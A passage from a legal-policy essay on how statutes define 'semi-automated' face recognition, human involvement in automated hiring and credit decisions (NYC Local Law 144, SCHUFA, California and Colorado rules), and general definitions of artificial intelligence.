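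Describing a function has been safer where other provisions limit the description's effects. "Artificial or prerecorded voice" is as open-ended as California's "in any other manner", but it has caused much less trouble because it applies only to calls, consent is a simple defense, and the FCC can grant exemptions. California's wiretapping provisions also allow consent, but no agency can exempt a harmless practice, so courts have to decide whether the law covers each new kind of software.

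## How far does "automated or semi-automated" reach?

Face recognition software only proposes possible matches, and a person usually chooses among them. Police could therefore argue that face recognition is not automatic, as Jordan Marks's gym argued about its text messages. Several laws on police use of the technology block this argument by covering any "automated or semi-automated" process.

### From a model bill to state law

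The phrase "automated or semi-automated" appears in the Center on Privacy & Technology's *Model Face Recognition Legislation* (2016), a bill that Georgetown Law researchers drafted for Congress or the states to adopt. The bill would have regulated police searches without banning them. For example, police would normally have needed a court order to search driver's license photos. The Center limited the bill to faces, but it noted that iris scanning, voice analysis and gait analysis were developing rapidly and offered to help anyone who wanted to draft a broader bill.

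San Francisco used the phrase "automated or semi-automated" in 2019, when it became the first major American city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition. The City of Berkeley (2019) quoted San Francisco's definition in a proposal that October. The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2020 began its definition with the same phrase, but the bill died in Congress without a vote. At the end of 2020, the governor of Massachusetts signed a law restricting police face recognition searches, now codified in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 220*.

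All four texts cover an "automated or semi-automated" process, but they differ on what the process must do and which features it must use.

| Text | What the process must do | Features it must use |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown model bill | Identify a person or attempt to | "the characteristics of his or her face" |
| San Francisco | "assists in identifying or verifying an individual" | "an individual's face" |
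| Federal bill | Assist in identifying a person, capture information about one, or log features to infer emotion, associations, activities or location | The face, or for inferences the face, head or body |
| Massachusetts | Assist in identifying or verifying a person or capture information about one; infer emotion, associations, activities or location | "face, head or body" |

"Verifying" covers one-to-one checks, in which software tests whether someone is the person they claim to be. "Assists" means the process need not identify anyone by itself.

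The Massachusetts definition has no "or" between the part about identifying people and the part about inferring their emotions or activities, which seems to be a drafting error. Under a literal reading, an ordinary search to find a suspect's name would meet the definition only if it also inferred the person's emotions or activities. The state's parallel definition for gait and voice does include the "or", so a court would probably read the missing word into the text.

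### Inside a police face search

A typical search combines work by software and by people:

1. **Probe image.** An officer or analyst chooses a picture of the unknown person, often a still from a security camera, and may crop or brighten it.
2. **Template.** Software converts the face into a face template.
3. **Candidates.** The software compares that template with those in a gallery, such as a collection of booking photos, and returns a ranked list of similar faces.
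4. **Examination.** A human examiner compares the candidates with the probe image and decides whether any of them could be the same person.
5. **Investigation.** A detective receives the name as a lead and is supposed to look for other evidence before making an arrest.

Steps 2 and 3 are clearly automated, but by then the software has only ranked people by similarity and has not identified anyone. If the Georgetown bill had covered only an "automated" process by which a person is identified, a police department could have argued that the bill did not apply because the examiner made the identification in step 4. The risk is greater with definitions such as the one in the *Biometric Technology Report* (2024) by the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Justice and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The report describes biometrics as "automated recognition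 of individuals" and does not mention semi-automated recognition.

The argument fails because a "semi-automated" process includes both the software's ranking and the examiner's choice. The detective's work in step 5 is harder to describe as part of that process, but San Francisco also restricts the use of information obtained from face recognition, so its ban can still apply when the detective uses a name obtained that way.

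The word "assists" in San Francisco's definition overlaps with "semi-automated". A ranked list assists in identifying someone even when a person makes the final decision, so the definition would probably cover ordinary searches even if it omitted "semi-automated". The term helps if people also take part in the software's steps, for instance by marking the position of the eyes before the software computes a template.

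There are good reasons to cover searches that end with a human decision. In *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition*, a RAND report, Peterson, Jackson and colleagues (2023) ask how human and software errors combine and whether officers will accept results uncritically. They also point out that accuracy tests always include the right person in the gallery, which a real search may not, so an examiner may be choosing from a list on which every candidate is wrong. According to Fortune (2025), the Washington Post found that many officers make arrests based solely on matches even though their departments forbid it. A law that didn't apply when a person reviewed the results would exempt the searches that can lead to such arrests.

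### No ruling on the phrase

No court or regulator appears to have decided what "semi-automated" means in these laws. The FTC used the phrase in its 2025 children's privacy rule, but the main disputes over that definition were about other words. An early suit under San Francisco's ordinance, summarized in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. San Francisco*, was about police using surveillance cameras to monitor protesters, not the definition of face recognition.

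The absence of rulings is weak evidence that the phrase works. People may not know that they have grounds for a challenge, because police often do not disclose a search. In Jacksonville, Florida, for example, police used face recognition to identify a man who had sold $50 worth of cocaine and did not mention the search in their report, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021). Still, the known ways around these laws have depended on who ran the search, or on using software that doesn't analyze faces, rather than on whether a human made the final match.

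### Searches by another agency

The Markup examined 17 local bans and found six cities where officials had said police could still get face recognition results from others. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts technology that another government entity operates. Council member Ricky Burgess voted for it under protest and told his colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition." In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief thought officers could use results from other agencies and businesses. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) disagreed, because the city's ban prohibits spending any resources on face recognition, including officers' time.

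San Francisco's ban has no such exemption for other agencies. The Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) made it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition or any information obtained from it. A department that receives a result by accident does not violate the ban if it did not "request or solicit" the result and logs it.

The San Francisco Police Department (2023) disclosed that two officers had made four requests for searches in 2020 and 2021 despite the ban. Three went to a fusion center, an office where law enforcement agencies pool intelligence, and one went to the police in neighboring Daly City. None produced a match. The department gave no training on the ordinance until fourteen months after it took effect, but one officer made two of the requests almost five months after the whole force received a bulletin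 stating that the ban covered information from "city or non-city entities".

Other counts are slightly higher. MacMillan (2024) reviewed police documents for the Washington Post and found that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had repeatedly asked neighboring forces for help. FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help* puts the newspaper's totals at five requests from San Francisco and at least 13 from Austin. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports that San Francisco's police admitted to six.

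These requests plainly concerned a semi-automated process, but it is less clear whether they violated San Francisco's ban. A department that receives no match could say that it obtained no information. The answer would then depend on whether asking Daly City to run a search counts as "using" Daly City's software. The Georgetown bill avoided this question by regulating officers who "use or request" face recognition.

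An amendment passed in December 2019 made the text harder to apply. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019) limited the ban to face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". The same words follow the ban on information obtained from face recognition. There, they could describe the software that performs the search, which would make a search on Daly City's computers lawful, or where a city employee receives the result, which would make opening it on a police laptop unlawful. As with the comma in Duguid's case, the dispute is over what a phrase at the end of a sentence modifies.

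The second reading fits the rest of the ordinance better. If results from other agencies' software never counted, the exception for accidental receipt would serve almost no purpose. The police department also took the broader view in its bulletin. However, the first reading is grammatically natural, and a judge who reads ordinances literally could adopt it.

A 2020 case about illegal gunfire exposed another problem with the words "request or solicit". San Francisco police sent other agencies a bulletin asking for help identifying a man in a photo. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, ran a face search and replied with a name. Its director told The Markup that it does this for every identification request it receives. The police said several officers had already recognized the suspect. Government Technology reported that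 Chesa Boudin, the district attorney at the time, was unsure about using such evidence in a prosecution.

The first such bulletin could be an innocent request for help. But once a department knows that the center runs a face search for every request, sending it another photo is hard to distinguish from soliciting a search.

Massachusetts covers requests more directly, with a rule that applies to an agency "performing or requesting" a face search. The agency must submit a written request to the state's motor vehicle registry, the state police or the FBI. It also needs a court order, except in an emergency or to identify a dead person. A Massachusetts officer who emailed a photo to a neighboring town's police for a face search would violate the rule even if the search found nothing. The law still lets police receive face recognition evidence that nobody in government "knowingly solicited",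 such as a match volunteered by a shop. An officer who sent a general bulletin could use the same exception, at least the first time.

New Orleans police have argued most openly that requesting a face recognition search is not a "use" of the technology. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, describes Project NOLA, a private network of about 5,000 cameras, some of which recognize faces. City law allows limited searches but not face recognition as a surveillance tool. Emails show that officers were still sending photos to the network's operator in November 2025, months after police had supposedly paused the arrangement. A researcher filed complaints against those officers, which the department dismissed on the ground that they had only made requests. Stanley, who works for the ACLU, calls this reasoning ludicrous. It fits poorly with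 the law's purpose, since the officers wanted the software's results and got them by asking.

Enforcement would be difficult even if the definition used better verbs. In July 2024 the nonprofit Secure Justice sued San Francisco, alleging that police had run searches through neighboring agencies and left several out of their annual reports (KALW, 2024). The suit does not appear to have produced a ruling on the definition. People can sue only if the city fails to correct a violation within 30 days of notice, and it isn't obvious how a department would correct a search it has already run. According to the San Francisco Public Press, supervisors were due to consider a bill in 2026 that would have the city controller audit compliance every five years instead of annually.

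### Following people without their faces

Some newer software tracks people without using their faces. Track, made by the video analytics company Veritone, finds people in recorded video by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories, and can assemble a timeline of one person's movements across several cameras. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) reports that 400 customers used it, including police departments and universities. Ryan Steelberg, Veritone's chief executive, told the magazine that Track was meant to help find criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". The magazine could not establish whether police had adopted it in places that ban face recognition.

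Track is clearly "semi-automated" because an officer enters a description, the software finds people who fit it, and the officer chooses among them. It falls outside San Francisco's ban on face recognition because it does not work from "an individual's face". It also does not have to identify anyone by name, although its results could later lead police to a name.

San Francisco has a second definition that does cover it. The ordinance as now published (City and County of San Francisco, 2019) defines "surveillance technology" to include any software that processes visual information "capable of being associated with" a person. Its non-exhaustive list of examples includes gait recognition and software that monitors social media. A department normally needs the Board of Supervisors to approve a policy before it acquires such a tool. But since voters approved Proposition E in 2024, the police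 have had a year after they start using a tool to submit a policy, and they can keep using the tool unless the board disapproves. The broad definition therefore leads to a much weaker rule than the ban.

The Massachusetts definition seems to fit Track better, because body size is a physical characteristic of the "body" and a timeline of someone's movements is information about that person. But the law requires a written request only for a "facial recognition search", which it defines separately as comparing a picture of an unidentified person's face with images, excluding video, of identified people. Track searches video for people who may not have been identified, so an officer can use it without a court order.

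The broad term "face, head or body" therefore does little to restrict police. It mainly affects the exemptions, where it helps determine which outside evidence police may accept and what video-redaction software they may own.

The definition also excludes "the use of search terms to sort images in a database". Veritone could argue that Track does this when an officer searches for a tall man in a red jacket. The legislature may have had in mind a clerk who filters booking photos by age or hair color using labels people typed in. Software can now generate similar labels for everyone who appears in hours of footage, and the exclusion does not distinguish these from labels entered by hand.

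According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, Colorado's law covers technology that facilitates the "persistent tracking of individuals" only if the technology analyzes facial features. Adding tracking to a definition therefore does not extend it to systems that track people by other means if the definition still requires facial analysis.

Veritone has a reasonable argument that Track differs from facial recognition. It advertises that the software works "without using biometric data", as StateScoop (2024) reports, and people can change their clothes more easily than their faces. Nathan Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, replied in MIT Technology Review that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter has the same profile every day. His point is persuasive if a law is meant to stop police from following people around a city. But Track raises a different problem from mistaken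 identifications based on permanent face databases, and if a law is meant to prevent those, the legislature should decide separately how to regulate Track.

### Ordinary software that fits the definition

"Semi-automated" has no obvious lower limit, and neither San Francisco nor Massachusetts defines it. An examiner who uses a computer to enlarge two photographs and place them side by side is using software that assists in identifying someone from a face. So is a detective who filters booking photos by age and then recognizes a suspect. Photo apps that group pictures of the same person come closer to what legislators had in mind, but people mostly use them to find family pictures.

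A court could exclude the side-by-side comparison based on the ordinary meaning of "face recognition technology", much as the Ninth Circuit limited the Illinois list based on the word "identifier". Legislatures have mostly written exemptions instead. Massachusetts excludes sorting by search terms, and Colorado exempts consumer products that help people manage photos for personal use. Colorado also exempts the software that police use to redact images before releasing them, and that exemption itself uses the phrase "automated or semiautomated".

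San Francisco had to amend its ban within months. Read literally, the June 2019 text prohibited a city department from having any phone with built-in face unlocking, because the department would "retain" face recognition technology. The December amendment let departments keep such devices if they needed the other functions, could not delete the face function and did not use it, so city employees still may not unlock their work phones with their faces. Massachusetts lets police use face unlocking, which seems more sensible, since an officer who unlocks a phone isn't searching for anyone.

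Another way to avoid over-inclusion is to describe the search. A bill in the California Legislature (2023) defined the technology as a system that compares a probe image with a "reference photograph database" and generates possible matches to help identify the person. This wording covers searches with a human examiner without the term "semi-automated", and it excludes the side-by-side comparison because the software generates no matches. But it describes a mechanism, so it could become outdated as the autodialer definition did. An AI model that learned a person's face during training might name that person in a new photo without consulting a database. San Francisco's definition would cover that model because it requires only a process that assists in identifying someone by their face.

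## What happens when a law covers only tools that replace human judgment?

The word "semi-automated" in a law's definition brings face recognition searches under the law even though a person makes the final choice. By contrast, laws on hiring, lending and similar decisions often cover software only when it replaces a person's judgment. A company may then be able to avoid the law by having an employee look at the software's output, so the law's coverage depends on how much that employee has to do.

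### From "solely automated" to "assist"

The phrases below run from narrowest to widest, judged by their ordinary meaning.

| Qualifier | Where it appears | When the law covers a tool |
|---|---|---|
| "Solely" automated | Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation | Nobody plays a real part in the decision |
| "Replace or substantially replace" | California's privacy rules of 2025 | The business decides without a qualified reviewer |
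| "Substantially assist or replace" | New York City's Local Law 144 | The output does much of the work, even if a person decides |
| "Materially influence" | Colorado's 2026 act | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| "Substantial factor" | Colorado's 2024 act | The output assists the decision and could change it |
| "Assist" | The first step of the 2026 Colorado definition | The output helps with the decision at all |

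This order reflects only the wording of the laws. New York City's enforcement agency has read the phrase in the city's law so narrowly that it now belongs near the top, while the EU's highest court has interpreted Article 22 in a way that moves it toward the middle.

A regulator can also attach different duties to different degrees of human involvement. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* distinguish "solely automated", "human reviewed" and "human involved" processing. Companies must assess the risks of certain profiling in all three cases. They can refuse a customer's request to opt out only if a person meaningfully considered the data or the output and had authority to change the result.

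Illinois's law on AI in employment applies regardless of how far the software replaces a manager's judgment. Amendments in force since January 1, 2026, require employers to give notice about AI and prohibit its discriminatory use in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes as the success rate for one race or gender category divided by the rate for the most successful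 category.

The definition covers computational processes derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issue a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation. The employer must use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In April 2023 the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, issued a rule limiting this phrase to three situations:

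- The employer relies solely on the output and considers nothing else.
- The employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

Suppose an employer combines a software score with an interview and a writing test. The law covers the tool if the score counts for 40 percent and the other two for 30 percent each, but not if each counts for a third, even though the score may still determine who gets the job. This rule is clearer for employers than the word "substantially", but in ordinary English, a score that makes up a third of the result does substantially assist the decision. The rule also depends on weights that only the employer knows, and many recruiters never assign any.

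Few employers published audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (about 5 percent) and the required notices from 13 (about 3 percent). An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no audit on its website does not use such a tool, has concluded that its tool falls outside the definition, or is breaking the law. Groves and colleagues (2024), who interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, found that the law had left auditors, vendors and employers to decide among themselves what counted as a covered tool.

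The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found 17 instances of possible non-compliance at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city received only two complaints during the audit period. When auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, three quarters never reached the right department.

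The two sets of reviews are the best evidence of the effects of weak enforcement. City staff and state auditors examined the same companies under the same definition, so its wording cannot explain why city staff found one problem and the auditors found 17. The wording doesn't explain the misdirected calls either. However, the auditors found only possible violations, and some of those employers might have shown that their tools fell outside the rule.

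The definition probably explains part of the silence that Wright and colleagues found, though nobody has measured how much. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they don't have to tell anyone if they decide it doesn't. The audit found that the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to a summary from the comptroller's office reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). This lack of disclosure also helps explain why there were no complaints, since applicants are unlikely to complain about software that nobody mentioned.

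Better enforcement would catch employers who use a covered tool without an audit, but not employers who lawfully give a score the same weight as an interview. The city could learn how large each group is by requiring every employer that scores applicants with software to file a short statement, including its reasons if it thinks the law doesn't apply. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, and the New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

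### How a credit score became a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, concerns any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

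For years, companies could argue that Article 22 of the GDPR did not cover a decision if a human took any part in it. The Court of Justice of the European Union made that argument much weaker in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA for information about the data behind the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

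The court had to find a decision, based solely on automated processing, that had a significant effect. A computer had plainly produced the score without human help, but it was less clear whether a score could be a "decision" when a bank still had to accept or refuse the loan. The court read the word broadly, relying on the German court's description of what banks do. According to a passage quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

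The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection, as Matheson explains. If the bank alone counted as making a decision, people could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank generally could not explain a calculation it had never seen. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* reports that the court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

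The ruling kept the meaning of "solely" but located the decision at an earlier step, where no person was present, so the bank employee's involvement no longer mattered. The result depends on the facts, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, because the frequency of refusals showed that the score was a decision. SCHUFA could therefore send the same score to two banks and make an automated decision in only one case, depending on the banks' habits, and it may not know which. Facebook's face signatures posed a similar problem in Illinois because the same kind of number could identify a person only if the company held a matching template.

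Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the test to a program that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups. A lower court had thought Article 22 did not apply because counselors at the public employment service could change a person's group. The higher court sent the case back, because the answer depended on how strongly the counselors relied on the estimate. The gap in protection was much less of a concern here, since the employment service both calculated the estimate and used it. The ruling therefore suggests that the test also applies to an employer that runs its own hiring software.

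In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what explanation a person is owed for an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of a credit agency's automated assessment. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which procedures and principles the agency had actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

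The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but Parliament has since rewritten its test for solely automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. This wording directly addresses employees who approve whatever the computer proposes, but it leaves courts to decide what "meaningful" requires.

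### How California narrowed its rules

California's privacy statute requires the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules on automated decision-making technology but does not define the term. The agency's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) proposed covering technology that uses computation to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". The third category would have covered a score that a human reviewer used as a key factor.

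Businesses objected strongly, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to avoid stifling the AI industry, as Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports. In May 2025 the agency replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace". Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the final text, which defines the new phrase as using the technology's output "to make a decision without human involvement". A reviewer counts as human involvement only if he or she meets three conditions:

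- The reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output to make the decision.
- The reviewer analyzes the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's board adopted the rules in July 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply with this part. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency says the change focuses on a "higher-risk use", which it identifies as use without any human involvement. It also wanted to align with other jurisdictions and simplify compliance "at this time", and it reserved the right to revisit the definition later.

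The comments and replies in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* suggest that neither side was satisfied with the definition. Some businesses said that it still covered ordinary tools that had existed for decades, and one argued that the agency could regulate only fully automated systems. The agency answered that the statute refers to automated decision-making technology without the word "solely". Others objected that no reviewer could examine all "relevant" information and suggested "necessary" instead. The agency replied that a reviewer need not look at everything. It also refused to exempt software that searches applications by keyword, because an employer could use it to reject people without human involvement.

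Opponents of the change argued that businesses could now escape regulation by adding a token reviewer, as they said employers had done under Local Law 144. They cited research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when they have reason to doubt it. They asked the agency to return to a definition that covered tools used to "assist" a decision, or at least to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The agency thought that requirement unnecessary, since a person who analyzes an output must already take the time to do so. It called its test a "clear performance-based standard" and denied that businesses could exempt themselves by self-certification.

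The agency is right that the test is demanding on paper. An employee who glances at a score and clicks "approve" has not analyzed it, so the rules still apply. But the business first decides for itself whether its reviewers meet the standard, and if it decides they do, the consumer gets no notice under the rules. New York has the same problem, though its rule depends on how much weight the score gets, while California's depends on what the reviewer does.

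The agency also described its approach as consistent with the EU's, but that claim is less convincing after SCHUFA. A trained loan officer who reads every file but almost always follows the score would satisfy California's test for human involvement. In the EU, that pattern could make the score itself an automated decision, however carefully the officer read the files.

California's civil rights regulator uses wider wording in its employment discrimination rules, which have been in force since October 2025 and cover a computational process that "facilitates human decision making". A hiring tool can therefore fall outside the state's privacy rules because a recruiter makes the decision, but the employer is still responsible for the tool under the discrimination rules.

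### What remains of Colorado's 2024 act

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It applied to systems that made a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan, or that were a "substantial factor" in making one. To count as a substantial factor, a system's output had to assist the decision and be "capable of altering" its outcome, but it did not have to change the outcome in the particular case.

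The test never took effect because legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026 and then repealed it before the new date. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the new act takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. So as of December 2026, no court or agency has applied "substantial factor" to any decision. According to Alston & Bird, the new act drops the concept of "algorithmic discrimination" and relies on notices and disclosures.

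The replacement test in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* has two steps. First, the technology must produce output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The act's duties then apply only if the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision. This requires the output to be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than trivial) and to affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Mondaq considers this a higher bar than the old test because the output must affect the outcome.

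Some of the exclusions reflect how AI has changed ordinary office software. New York's definition excludes spreadsheets, among other tools, if they do not materially affect people. Colorado excludes them only if a person has to do the analysis and the spreadsheet does not rely on machine learning or a large AI model. Colorado also excludes a tool used solely by an individual to summarize or organize information for human review. That exclusion may prove broad, since a language model that reduces each job application to three lines determines what the recruiter sees, even though it produces no score.

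California's rules don't cover a technology that has a qualified human reviewer, whereas Colorado treats human review mainly as a remedy. In Colorado, a person who receives an adverse outcome can request reconsideration by a trained reviewer who examines the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output", to the extent this is commercially reasonable.

Businesses have tried to bring the California approach into Colorado's regulations. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked the attorney general for a stricter threshold, citing California's "replace or substantially replace" wording. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for "materially influence". According to Ogletree Deakins, the first would exempt only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" factor, and an output could count even if other factors mattered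 more. According to Byte Back (2026), the second made it easier for a business to show that a person had exercised independent judgment. The department chose the second in an interim draft on October 6.

The interim draft rules presume that a tool's output materially influenced a decision when the output concerns the individual and is "consistent with the outcome", and the decision-maker reviewed it. A business can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and "penalizes accuracy". A careful reviewer will often agree with a good tool without having been influenced by it.

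The criticism is fair for a single decision. It also means the presumption will apply more often as tools improve, even if the wording stays the same. But the business has evidence of how its reviewers work and the applicant has none, which is a good reason to make the business produce it. A pattern of decisions would be better evidence than one match. SCHUFA's score counted as a decision because banks followed it in almost all cases, and a regulator could ask how often reviewers depart from the tool's recommendation. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organizations asked for stronger rules at the end of October. The attorney general must adopt final rules by January 1, 2027.

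### One ranking tool under each test

Suppose a hiring tool ranks 500 applicants. A recruiter reads the top 20 applications, interviews five people and hires one. Nobody reads the other 480. The table shows how each qualifier would probably apply if the law otherwise covered the employer.

| Qualifier | The 480 whom nobody read | The 20 whom the recruiter read |
|---|---|---|
| "Solely" automated, after SCHUFA | Covered | Covered if the recruiter draws strongly on the ranking |
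| "Replace or substantially replace" | Covered | Not covered if the recruiter meets the three conditions |
| "Substantially assist or replace", under the city's rule | Covered | Covered if the rank outweighs every other criterion or overrules the recruiter |
| "Materially influence" | Covered | Presumed covered if the choice matches the ranking |
| "Substantial factor" | Covered | Covered |
| "Assist" | Covered | Covered |

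Even the narrowest qualifier covers most of the applicants, because the ranking alone eliminated them. Each of those 480 rejections was a decision, although an employer might argue that the only decision was whom to hire and that a person made it. The GDPR's recitals give "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what Article 22 covers. The recruiter did choose to stop at 20, but making that choice did not involve looking at anyone's application.

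Laws that cover the same tool can still impose different duties on an employer. New York would require a published bias audit. California would require notice before the tool is used, but the employer might not have to offer an opt-out. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes an exception to the opt-out requirement for a tool used solely to assess ability to perform the job, if it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Colorado would require the employer to give each rejected applicant an explanation within 30 days and, on request, human review where commercially reasonable.

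The tests differ more for the 20. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, thinks a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list would trigger Colorado's proposed presumption. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked the state to recognize that automated sorting for human review does not materially influence a decision. That argument has some force for the applicants whom the software sends to a person, but very little for those the software leaves out. The act also expressly mentions "ranking" and "constraining".

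Now suppose the employer tells the recruiter to skim all 500 applications, with the ranking visible, and consider three criteria of equal weight. At ten seconds each, this takes about 83 minutes. The tool would probably fall outside New York's rule, because the employer no longer relies solely on the ranking or gives it the most weight. In California, the employer would have to show that ten seconds was enough to analyze the ranking and the relevant information, which seems doubtful. A European court would ask how often the recruiter picked someone from outside the top 20. In Colorado, the presumption would still apply whenever the result matched the ranking, and the employer would need evidence that the recruiter had judged the applications independently.

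## Why do general definitions of AI keep being rewritten?

Laws on hiring and lending software apply only to certain technical kinds of software, even when a person had little part in the decision. New York's hiring law, for example, names machine learning and several other techniques. Newer laws regulate AI as such, so their drafters had to define it. The table compares five texts written between 2018 and 2024. Two come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that issues non-binding recommendations.

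| Text | Objectives | How the system works | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defense act, 2018 | None required | Any of five descriptions | No list |
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | No description | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| EU proposal, 2021 | "human-defined" | Uses a technique from an annexed list | "such as" content, predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| OECD revision, 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | "infers" how to generate outputs | "such as" predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
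| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | "infers" how to generate outputs | "such as" predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |

### Five descriptions for the Defense Department

Congress wrote the 2018 definition for a section on how the Defense Department should organize its work on AI. The term "includes" five things, and a system needs to match only one:

- a system that works in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learns from data
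- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, thought, communication or physical action
- a system designed to think or act like a human
- a set of techniques designed to approximate a cognitive task
- a system designed to act rationally

Some of this wording echoes a leading textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which sorts definitions of AI by whether they concern thinking or acting, and whether they compare machines with people or with an ideal of rationality. As a legal test, the wording could cover a thermostat, which keeps a room warm in unpredictable weather without oversight, or a calculator, since multiplication was a cognitive task when clerks did it by hand. The advantage of this breadth is that language models, which barely existed in 2018, fit several of the descriptions without an amendment.

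The definition's breadth caused few problems in its original setting, a research program, because including too many projects penalized nobody. It mattered more in March 2024, when the White House budget office told federal agencies to use the same definition to decide which of their systems needed safeguards. The office's memo added that the term does not cover software that only follows human-written rules.

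### How "content" entered the definition

The OECD's 2019 definition was much shorter. It covered a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for a set of "human-defined objectives". Congress copied this wording into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and added a sentence under which AI systems perceive an environment, turn what they perceive into models, and use those models to formulate options.

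Chatbots and image generators, which mainly produce text and pictures, then became popular. In November 2023 the OECD's members added "content" to the definition's list of outputs. According to the OECD, the addition clarified that the definition applies to generative AI, and content is technically a subset of the three older outputs.

A language model does work by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. But an ordinary reader would not call a poem or a faked photograph a prediction, and courts usually give undefined words their ordinary meaning. A company facing a penalty under the 2019 wording could reasonably have argued that its image generator was not covered. The revision also put "such as" before the list of outputs, which may matter more in the long run. The 2019 list lacked that phrase, so the next new kind of output would have raised the same question.

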